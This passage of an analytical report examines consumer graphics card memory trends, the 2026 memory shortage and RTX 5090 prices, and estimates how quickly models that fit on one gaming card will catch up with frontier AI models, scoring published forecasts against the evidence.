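The table applies this to several pairs of dates from the same series.

| Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 480 to GTX 1080 Ti (2010 to 2017) | 7.3-fold | 2.4 years |
| GTX 480 to RTX 5090 (2010 to 2025) | 21-fold | 3.4 years |
| RTX 2080 Ti to RTX 3090 (2018 to 2020) | 2.2-fold | 1.8 years |
| GTX 1080 Ti to RTX 5090 (2017 to 2025) | 2.9-fold | 5.1 years |
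| RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 (2020 to 2025) | 1.3-fold | 10.5 years |
| RTX 3090 to the present (2020 to December 2026) | 1.3-fold | 15 years |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all ten memory sizes gives a doubling time of three years. People can therefore cite correctly calculated doubling times of two or three years to argue that gaming cards will soon hold much larger models, or of ten or fifteen years to argue that they won't.

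The fastest period in the table is partly the result of a name change. Nvidia used to sell cards with extra memory as Titans. The Titan X of 2016 cost $1,200 and had 12 GB, 1 GB more than the GTX 1080 Ti, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 Ti Founders Edition 11 GB Review*. The Titan RTX had 24 GB in December 2018, almost two years before the RTX 3090, but cost $2,499. The RTX 3090 then took over the Titan's role under the GeForce name. If Titans count as gaming cards, the sudden jump in 2020 disappears, and the maximum went from 24 to 32 GB in just over six years, a doubling time of about 15 years.

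Following one brand also hides some variation. AMD's Radeon VII had 16 GB in February 2019, when the top GeForce card had 11.

The five-year figure is probably the most useful of these. It covers the period since memory stopped getting much cheaper, and it doesn't depend on a single step from 24 to 32 GB as the ten-year figure does. But a doubling time is a poor guide to the next two or three years, because the maximum will stay at 32 GB until somebody launches a gaming card with more.

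### What people own

Few people have the best card on sale. The main evidence is Valve's monthly survey of the computers of people who use Steam, its online store for PC games and the largest of its kind. In November 2026, 35.0 percent of the computers had 8 GB of GPU memory, 20.8 percent had 12 GB, 17.1 percent had 16 GB and 2.3 percent had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The most common card, the 12 GB RTX 5070, had a share of 3.7 percent.

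So more than half of these computers have 8 or 12 GB of GPU memory, too little for any of the 27B to 35B models at 4 bits. Most computers in the survey could hold the rest of the weights in system memory, since about 41 percent have 16 GB and 37 percent have 32 GB, but a dense model would then run much more slowly.

The memory figures are unreliable, though. The share with 16 GB was 8.1 percent in November 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* puts it at 25.9 percent in July 2026, but by November it had fallen to 17.1 percent. The real share would not fall by a third in four months. Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) says the latest swings look like a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects memory, and GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX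 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* also suspects a change of method. Valve admitted early in the year that it had misreported the memory of some cards, according to Tom's Hardware.

The July figure was probably too high. HotHardware noted that the most popular card available with 16 GB, the RTX 5060 Ti, had a share of only 2.4 percent, including its 8 GB version. It guessed that Valve was counting graphics chips that share the computer's main memory. The July results also support this guess, because the share of computers with 64 GB of GPU memory rose by half a percentage point, and no gaming card has 64 GB.

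Valve said in 2021 that Steam had 132 million monthly users. If it still has at least that many, and the survey is roughly representative, about three million of their computers have 24 GB, though some of those may be machines with shared memory. A capable model that needs a 24 GB card would be out of reach for most gamers but would still have a very large number of potential users.

### Why memory became scarce in 2026

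Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the type of chip used for graphics memory, a PC's main memory and the stacked memory in data-centre AI chips. Micron has said that stacked memory needs about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary PC memory. When AI companies order more of it, the manufacturers have less capacity for graphics and PC memory, and gamers have to compete with much richer customers for the remaining supply.

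Graphics cards also compete with AI hardware more directly. The RTX 5090 uses the GB202 processor, which Nvidia also puts in workstation cards that companies buy for AI. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) reported an industry rumour in October that Nvidia was ending production of the RTX 5090 to save these processors for the workstation cards.

#### The 3 GB chips

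The effect on memory capacity is clearest in the RTX 50 Super cards, an expected update to the current range. Current gaming cards use GDDR7 memory chips that hold 2 GB each. Each chip takes up 32 bits of the memory interface, so the RTX 5090's 512-bit interface has room for 16 chips, or 32 GB. The Super cards were supposed to use 3 GB chips. Swapping the chips one for one would increase a 12 GB card to 18 GB and a 16 GB card to 24 GB, without a new processor.

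By July the Super cards were reportedly ready, but 3 GB memory chips cost two to three times as much as 2 GB ones, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*. Since a 3 GB chip holds 50% more, each gigabyte cost 1.3 to 2 times as much. By October Nvidia had reportedly put the Super cards on hold, and Judd wrote in December that it had apparently cancelled them. The cards probably wouldn't have raised the 32 GB maximum, but they could have offered 24 GB, enough for a 27B model at 4 bits, at a much lower price.

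Nvidia re-released the 12 GB RTX 3060 in 2026, more than five years after its launch, and by July it was again the most popular card on Steam, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. It uses an older type of memory, GDDR6, so making it doesn't take GDDR7 chips from other cards. The RTX 5070, which also has 12 GB, overtook it in November.

#### New factories

Memory makers are building more capacity, but a new factory takes years. Samsung said in November 2025 that a new production line at its Pyeongtaek site would start operating in 2028. A month later, Micron said it expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027. A factory reaches full output well after it produces its first wafers, so these two plants are unlikely to affect card prices much before 2028. They may not do so even then if AI companies buy most of the memory they produce.

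### Whether anyone can buy an RTX 5090

The price of the RTX 5090 more than tripled between its launch and the autumn of 2026. A standard card cost $5,090 on September 1, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*. Ten days later, the cheapest in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times the list price, TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported. By mid-September, the card had disappeared from online stores in the United States and resellers were asking up to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

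Businesses may have bought many of the cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) describes purchases for AI servers, but TechRadar warned in a headline that the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. Several retailers' listings independently confirm the price rise.

Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, reportedly told Taiwanese reporters that the company had not discontinued the RTX 5090 and would keep shipping it, though supplies were limited (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, October 17). Nvidia had not responded to Tom's Hardware's request for official comment.

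Supply in November fits his account better than it fits the rumour. On November 8, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that most cards at the large American retailers were out of stock. Amazon had one for $7,679.80, and complete PCs with the card started at about $9,000. A week later, the electronics retailer Newegg had 21 models available from $6,599, 11 of which it sold itself (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). The restock doesn't prove that Nvidia is making more, because stores could still be selling the last of the production run.

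At $6,599, the RTX 5090 costs $206 per gigabyte of memory, more than any card in the series since the GTX 780 Ti in 2013. Defining consumer hardware as a single gaming card with up to 32 GB is therefore becoming generous. The next card down in the current range, the RTX 5080, has 16 GB. Anyone who needs more than 16 GB for less than the price of an RTX 5090 has to look for a used 24 GB card or one from another manufacturer.

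### Rumours about the next generation

Nvidia has announced nothing about its next gaming cards, which the press calls the RTX 60 or RTX 6000 series. All the dates in circulation are rumours, and they conflict:

- On September 16, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reported a rumour that the cards would launch in 2027.
- Six days later, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6000 GPUs rumored for 2028, not next year* reported that Kopite7kimi, a well-known leaker, expected them in 2028 because Nvidia had postponed them again.

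The last two top cards launched 25 and 27 months after their predecessors, so the usual schedule would put the next one in the spring of 2027. The memory shortage gives Nvidia a good reason to wait, and in December Judd was still writing of a possible delay. A launch in 2028 looks somewhat more likely than one in 2027, but leakers are often wrong, and Nvidia's plans may change.

The next top card's memory size is just as uncertain. With the same 512-bit interface and 3 GB chips, it would have 48 GB. A 48 GB card released in January 2028 would be almost exactly on the five-year doubling trend. If 3 GB chips remain expensive, Nvidia could keep the maximum at 32 GB for another generation, as it did with 11 GB in 2018 and 24 GB in 2022.

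Nvidia can already build a card with much more memory. Its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, combines the RTX 5090's processor with 96 GB by using 3 GB chips and mounting them on both sides of the board. So the price of memory and Nvidia's decision to charge professional users more for it are what limit the memory on gaming cards. A serious competitor or a fall in memory prices could raise that limit faster than any trend in the series implies.

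### Other ways to get more memory

People who want to run a larger model at home can already buy hardware with more than 32 GB of memory. The table compares the main options with an RTX 5090. It lists launch prices, most of which the shortage has probably raised since. The last column divides the memory bandwidth by the 17.1 GB that a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B takes up, which gives an upper limit on the model's speed with an empty cache.

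| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Launch price | Limit for a dense 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 (2025) | 105 tokens/s |
| Two RTX 3090s | 48 GB | 936 GB/s each | $1,499 each (2020) | 55 tokens/s, using one card at a time |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | About $8,500 (2025) | 105 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro with M4 Max | 128 GB, shared | 546 GB/s | $4,699 (2024) | 32 tokens/s |
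| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | $3,999 (2025) | 16 tokens/s |
| Framework Desktop with Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB, shared | 256 GB/s | $1,999 (2025) | 15 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 GB, shared | 819 GB/s | $9,499 (2025) | 48 tokens/s |

#### Shared memory

Machines with shared memory offer the most capacity for the money. At launch, the Framework Desktop cost the same as an RTX 5090 and had four times the memory but a seventh of the bandwidth. A dense 70B model, which takes about 40 GB at 4 bits, could generate at most 7 tokens per second on either the Framework Desktop or the DGX Spark. At that speed, an agent that writes 110,000 tokens per task would need more than four hours per task.

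These machines are much faster with a mixture-of-experts model. At 4.5 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B can run at up to 46 tokens per second on the Framework Desktop and 98 on the MacBook Pro, compared with 22 on the gaming PC that kept part of the model in system memory. The Mac Studio could hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4 bits.

Shared-memory machines are also slower at reading text, which agents do a lot. A model can process many input tokens together, so reading speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate, and a laptop or small desktop chip calculates much more slowly than an RTX 5090. An agent that opens twenty source files will take longer to start writing on a shared-memory machine.

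#### Two gaming cards

Two used RTX 3090s are a popular way to get 48 GB because used 3090s usually sell for much less than their launch price. In the simplest arrangement, the software puts some of the model's layers on each card and the cards take turns, so the second card adds memory but no speed. A 40 GB model could then reach at most 23 tokens per second. Software can also split each layer so that both cards work at once, but then they have to exchange data constantly.

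Two RTX 5090s would give 64 GB of memory, but they are awkward to combine. According to NVIDIA, the card doesn't support NVLink, the company's fast connection between cards, and draws up to 575 watts. A pair would draw up to 1,150 watts, not counting the rest of the computer, and would cost over $13,000 at Newegg's lowest November price.

#### Workstation cards

The RTX PRO 6000 is technically the simplest option because it works like a gaming card with three times the memory, so models don't need to be split across cards. At launch it cost more than four times as much as an RTX 5090, which put it far beyond most hobbyists' budgets. Because of the shortage, by November 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 at Newegg cost more than three-quarters of the workstation card's launch price. If Nvidia continues to direct its processors and memory to professional products, home users who want to run larger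 models may increasingly buy those products instead of waiting for a gaming card with more memory.

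## Putting the rates together: projections and published forecasts

Whether the lag grows or shrinks depends on how quickly small models gain density and cards gain memory, compared with how quickly frontier models gain density and size.

### From growth rates to a change in the lag

The rates are easiest to compare in doublings per month, which is 1 divided by the doubling time in months. Something that doubles once a year grows at 1/12, or about 0.083, doublings per month. Rates in this unit can be added, because if a model's density and size both double, its effective size doubles twice.

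The calculation needs four rates:

- d_F is the growth in density of frontier models.
- s is the growth in their number of parameters.
- d_C is the growth in density of consumer-GPU models.
- m is the growth in the memory of the card.

After t months, the effective sizes of the best frontier model (F) and the best consumer-GPU model (C) are

log₂ F(t) = f + (d_F + s) t

log₂ C(t) = c + (d_C + m) t

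where f and c are the starting values. The lag L is how far back we have to go to find a frontier model with the same effective size as the current consumer-GPU model, so C(t) = F(t − L). Solving for L gives

L = (f − c) / (d_F + s) + t × (d_F + s − d_C − m) / (d_F + s)

The first term is the lag at the start. The second shows that, every month, the lag changes by

(d_F + s − d_C − m) / (d_F + s) months

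If models that run on consumer GPUs improve at 80 percent of the frontier's rate, their lag behind the frontier grows by a fifth of a month every month.

When density grows equally fast for both kinds of model, d_F and d_C cancel in the numerator, leaving s − m. The lag then widens whenever frontier models grow faster than card memory, no matter how quickly density improves.

Two illustrative cases show the size of the effect. Suppose frontier models double in size every year (s = 1/12) and card memory doubles about every ten years (m = 0.008), roughly the rate from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090. If density doubles every 3.5 months, as in the Densing Law, the lag changes each month by

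(1/12 − 0.008) / (1/3.5 + 1/12) ≈ 0.20 months

which is about 2.4 months a year. If density doubles only every 12 months, the lag widens by about 5.4 months a year. The difference in size grows equally fast in both cases, but when progress is slow, it takes longer to make up the same difference.

The memory assumption matters much less. With a five-year doubling time for memory, the two results fall to 2.2 and 4.8 months a year, and with no new memory they rise to 2.7 and 6.0. Even as the lag widens, the effective size of the best consumer-GPU model still grows more than 11-fold every year in the first case.

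The formula can also estimate the lag, but it fits the evidence less well here. Qwen4-Max has about 70 times as many parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is 6.1 doublings. If the two were equally dense, the small model would be 17 months behind at the faster rate and 37 months behind at the slower one, but most measured lags are around a year or less. Either small models are already denser than large ones, or the extra parameters of a very large model add less capability than their number suggests. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make effective size only a rough guide to the frontier.

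### How fast frontier models are growing

The companies with the most capable models don't publish parameter counts, so s is the least certain of the four rates. The lowest estimate comes from the research firm Omdia, which found that frontier models have grown by about 5 percent a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). At that rate the lag would barely change. But the largest models had grown more than 100-fold in the two years before 2021, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the starting date.

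Open-weight models have grown much faster. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best of them in July 2024, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is a sevenfold increase in two years, or a doubling every 8.6 months. Some of this growth comes from the switch from dense models to mixtures of experts, which add parameters without a proportional increase in compute per token.

Spending on compute gives an indirect estimate of how fast closed models are growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. As a rule of thumb, parameter count rises with the square root of training compute, so those rates would allow their models to grow 2-fold and 1.7-fold a year, respectively. The estimate is rough because the companies also use compute to serve customers and run experiments, and because a dollar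 buys more compute each year.

| Basis for the estimate | Growth in size per year | Change in lag per year, density doubling in 3.5 months | Change in lag per year, density doubling in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia's parameter counts | 1.05-fold | −0.1 months | −0.3 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 1.7-fold | +2.0 months | +4.7 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2-fold | +2.4 months | +5.4 months |
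| Large open-weight models, 2024 to 2026 | 2.6-fold | +3.2 months | +6.5 months |

Bojie Li's recall probes are consistent with almost any of these. They put GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI lists GPT-4, released three years earlier, at 1.8 trillion. OpenAI's models could therefore have doubled in size every year or shrunk over that period.

Developers also have good reasons to limit model size. The Decoder describes an earlier Epoch forecast that GPT-5 and Claude 4 would match or slightly exceed the original GPT-4 in size, with slower growth over the following three years. Epoch's analysts thought that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters might perform better and cost less than one with 100 trillion, because developers can use the compute for longer reasoning instead. Outsiders can't check the size forecast without the models' parameter counts.

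### A check that needs no parameter counts

The same reasoning works on any scale where progress is roughly linear over time. The lag then changes each month by 1 minus the ratio of the two rates of improvement, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the size of the frontier models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a reasonable scale for this. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models that fit on one card, gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8 in August 2025 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April 2026. That is a gain of 8.2 points in just over eight months, or 11.9 points a year. The lag therefore widened by

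1 − 11.9 / 14 ≈ 0.15 months

every month, or about 1.8 months a year. Starting from Phi-4 in December 2024 instead gives a rate of 10.5 points a year and a widening of 3.0 months.

When it came out, gpt-oss-20b was about 11 months behind Epoch's trend line for the frontier, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was about 12.5 months behind. The difference is well within the error, since the 90 percent range for gpt-oss-20b alone runs from 128 to 139 points, or more than nine months of frontier progress. The index estimates therefore fit the first illustrative case, but a steady lag is also possible.

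It also shows how much the result depends on the frontier's rate of progress. Before reasoning models, frontier scores rose by only 6 points a year. If the frontier returned to that rate and small models kept gaining 12 points a year, the lag would shrink by about a month every month. Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier scores on a similar scale and projected a three-year gain twice as large as the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, which could slow down.

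### When small models could improve faster

The lag shrinks only if density grows faster for consumer-GPU models than for frontier models by more than s − m. With s = 1/12 and m = 0.008, that difference is 0.075 doublings per month. To keep the lag constant, the density of consumer-GPU models would have to double every 2.8 months if frontier density doubles every 3.5 months, or about every 6.3 months if frontier density doubles every 12 months.

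Several things could produce such a difference for a while. Developers of small models can copy methods that a frontier laboratory has already shown to work, and can speed this up with distillation, which Cloutier and colleagues give as one reason nothing stays secret for long. Anthropic credits large-scale distillation with keeping Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, though it has a commercial interest in preventing others from copying its models. Developers can also train a small model on far more text per parameter than would be practical for a large one, or design it around a consumer GPU's limits, as Thinking Machines did when it reused layers in Inkling 2 Mini.

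None of these advantages lasts indefinitely. Copying helps less as the copy approaches the original, and a small model eventually gains little from training on more text. A faster rate for small models is therefore more plausible for a year after a breakthrough than for a decade.

### How a fixed share stalls progress

The formula assumes that density can keep doubling, but better training may not shrink the share of a model that stores facts.

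Suppose a task now needs a 200B model, of which 10B hold facts. Better training halves the other 190B every 3.5 months and leaves the facts alone. After t months, the required size in billions of parameters is

N(t) = 10 + 190 × 2^(−t/3.5)

This falls to about 22B after 14 months and 11B after 28, and then hardly at all.

| Reduction in required size | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| 200B to 100B | 3.8 months |
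| 100B to 50B | 4.1 months |
| 50B to 25B | 5.0 months |
| 25B to 12.5B | 9.0 months |
| 12.5B to 6.25B | Never |

The first three halvings look almost like a steady trend. A line fitted to them gives a halving time of a little over four months, and someone relying on it could easily expect a 4B model to do the job two years after the start. The backtest of the Densing Law showed a similar pattern, agreeing well at 9B and poorly for the smallest models. A fixed store of facts is only one possible reason for the poor agreement.

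The stall may not matter for a 32 GB card, which can hold about 35B parameters at 4 bits with room for a long text. In this example, the required size falls to 35B after 10.2 months. It would take 8.8 months if no parameters held facts, so storing the facts adds only about six weeks. If the task needed 30B parameters of facts, the wait would be 18 months, and if it needed 40B, the model would never fit.

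At 2 bits each, ten billion parameters could store 20 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A coding agent that can read documentation should need to store much less. The stall is a more serious problem for 8 GB and 12 GB cards, and for tasks in which an agent must recognise many obscure things when nothing prompts it to look them up.

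A fixed share could still widen the lag on a 32 GB card if frontier tasks come to depend on more and more stored knowledge, because the amount of incompressible knowledge would grow while the card's space for it stayed the same.

### The 88-day combined doubling time

Xiao and colleagues combined the growth in density with improvements in hardware and concluded that the largest effective model a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. They took the hardware rate from an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. Rates add, so the combined doubling time is

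1 / (1/99 + 1/767) ≈ 88 days

The 99 days come from rounding the slope of their trend line to 0.007. The unrounded slope gives them 95 days, which would make the answer about 85.

Computing power is the wrong quantity for deciding which models a card can run. A chip that calculates twice as fast with the same memory holds the same model and, for the most part, only reads text faster. If memory replaces computing power in the formula, the hardware rate becomes much lower:

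| Hardware rate | Combined doubling time |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, doubling in 2.1 years | 88 days |
| Memory of the top card, doubling in 5.1 years | 94 days |
| Memory of the top card, doubling in 10.5 years | 96 days |
| A card the user already owns | 99 days |

The correction changes the doubling time only slightly because density accounts for nearly all of the growth either way. But the difference compounds. Over two years, an 88-day doubling time gives a 314-fold increase and a 96-day one gives about 190-fold.

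The price of memory makes a larger difference. Xiao and colleagues' claim is about chips of the same price, but the RTX 5090 rose from $1,999 at launch to at least $6,599 at Newegg in November 2026. A fixed budget therefore bought less than a third as much memory as 22 months earlier. For a new buyer over that period, higher hardware prices offset part of the growth in density, and the combined doubling time was about 134 days.

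Tsinghua University repeats the argument in its account of the Densing Law and concludes that phones and other small devices will run increasingly powerful models. That may well be true, but the improvement will have to come almost entirely from better models.

### Published forecasts

#### Forecasts that can already be scored

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a forecast by a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The delay had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026, two days ago.

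That did not happen. In early December the four highest scores on the index belonged to closed models, led by Claude Fable 5.2 with 65. Dborin never had much confidence in that projection. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average delay stayed almost flat at just under five months, and this result has held up much better than the headline projection. The delay had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown somewhat on most other tests.

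Epoch AI's list of its main findings of 2025 includes a less precise forecast, that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. This was just about true on the ECI in April 2026, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 145.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best frontier model of exactly a year earlier, has a score of 144.6.

Four months later the target was GPT-5's 150.0, and no model in Epoch's data that clearly fits on one card had reached it. Qwen3.8-27B might have, but it came out a day after the newest model in the data. Then, in November, Epoch changed how it calculates the index, so newer scores may not be directly comparable.

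In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) says he predicted in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, and that this happened by March. He names no benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 27B model matched Opus 4.5 in April. By that measure, his date was about a month early and he overestimated the hardware needed. On the broader ECI, April's small models were still about five points behind Opus 4.5.

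#### Forecasts still open

Osman's main forecast is that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. He bases it on the Densing Law and calls it conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters by his count, so matching it with a 35B model means halving the parameter count 4.4 times, or once every 4.1 months to meet his forecast. At the law's rate, this would take a little over 15 months. At the more cautious rate of six months per halving, it would take until the autumn of 2028.

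By one measure, his forecast has almost come true already. Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index in August, two months after GLM-5.2's release, but was still eight points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Whether the forecast is judged correct in 2027 could therefore depend on which test is used.

Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to fit in 16 GB on an ordinary laptop by early 2029. That date is for matching Fable 5 on benchmarks, and he expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, until late 2029 or early 2030. He assumes that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months and that laptops don't improve, and he considers the second assumption conservative.

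The blogger solresol forecasts by adding two delays. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 8 months, and consumer GPUs trail open-weight models by another 10 to 20, which puts consumer GPUs 14 to 28 months behind the frontier. On this basis, a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos should run on a consumer GPU in 2028, or perhaps 2029. The second delay is more a judgement than a measurement, and the total is longer than nearly all of the measured lags. The total might suit difficult agentic work better than exam questions, since solresol also expects small models to match frontier models' features before their reliability.

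Yuchen Jin made the most optimistic and least specific of these forecasts. In a post that ℏεsam (2026) shared on X, Jin predicted that a gaming PC will run "Fable 5-class intelligence" at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Jin compared two PCs. In 2024, one with an RTX 4090 ran a 70B model at about 2 tokens per second, and in 2026, one with an RTX 5090 ran the 284B DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24 tokens per second. Neither model fits entirely on the card, so the prediction is about PCs with a lot of system memory. It could come true even if models that do fit on the card remain well behind.

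The last three forecasts are easier to compare from a common starting point. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agentic tests in the summer of 2026, so the table assumes that this level took 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. It shows how quickly the required size would have to halve for each forecast to come true. It also assumes that 16 GB of memory holds a 20B model and a 32 GB card holds a 35B model.

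| Forecast | Deadline | Required halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Pateder, 16 GB | Early 2029 | 4.3 months |
| solresol, consumer GPU | During 2028 | 2.8 to 4.7 months |
| Jin, if the model must fit on a 32 GB card | End of 2027 | 2.8 months |
| Jin, if a 284B model in a PC counts | End of 2027 | 5.3 months |

Most of these rates are plausible if the Densing Law holds for agentic work, but too fast if the required size halves only every six months. Starting from Kimi K3 may also understate the rates needed. It was about five points behind Fable 5 on the ECI, so an open-weight model that matches Fable 5 may have arrived later, which would leave less time. But Kimi K3 was probably not the smallest model that could have reached this level, so fewer halvings might be enough.

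### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

The three scenarios below are for someone who keeps one 32 GB card, so m is zero. In all of them, frontier density doubles every six months and frontier size doubles every 12 months. The scenarios differ only in how fast small models improve.

The starting lag is also uncertain. The ECI showed a lag of roughly 12 months in April 2026. At these rates, the 70-fold size difference between the two Qwen4 models implies a lag of about 24 months if they are equally dense, and the newest terminal tests also suggest a longer lag than the ECI does. The table therefore gives two dates for the arrival of a model as good as Claude Fable 5.

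| | Narrowing | Slow widening | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of small models doubles every | 3.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Change in lag per year | −1.7 months | +4 months | +8 months |
| Lag in December 2028, from 12 months now | 9 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| Growth in the card's effective model size by then | 116-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Fable 5's level on the card, from a 12-month lag | May 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
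| Fable 5's level on the card, from a 24-month lag | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

In the **narrowing** scenario, small models follow the Densing Law on agentic work while the frontier improves at a little over half that rate. This could happen if distillation keeps getting better, or if frontier laboratories run into limits that small models haven't reached. It would reverse the recent trend, since both the ECI and the comparison of open and closed models suggest that the gap has been growing slowly. The scenario is wrong if the lag, measured on the same tasks, is longer at the end of 2027 than it is now.

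**Slow widening.** Density grows equally fast in all models, and the lag widens only because frontier models also get larger. This seems the most likely of the three scenarios, although the ECI figures of 1.8 to 3.0 months a year suggest that a widening of four months a year may be somewhat too high. Even with the wider lag, by December 2028 the card could run a model as capable as a 560B model with today's density. A lag that shrinks during 2027, or grows by more than six months, would rule this scenario out.

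In the **stall** scenario, small models improve at half the frontier's rate. This could happen because small models can't store enough facts, or because long tasks need a larger model to keep track of them. It could also happen if the few companies that train nearly all of the good small models stopped releasing the weights. At a 12-month doubling time, a model would need at least 17B parameters to match Qwen4-35B-A3B by the end of 2027. A 9B model that matches it by then on new agentic tasks would rule out the stall.

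Upgrading from a 32 GB card to a 48 GB card adds only 0.6 doublings. Because frontier models gain a quarter of a doubling every month, the upgrade would give a one-time reduction in the lag of about 2.3 months.
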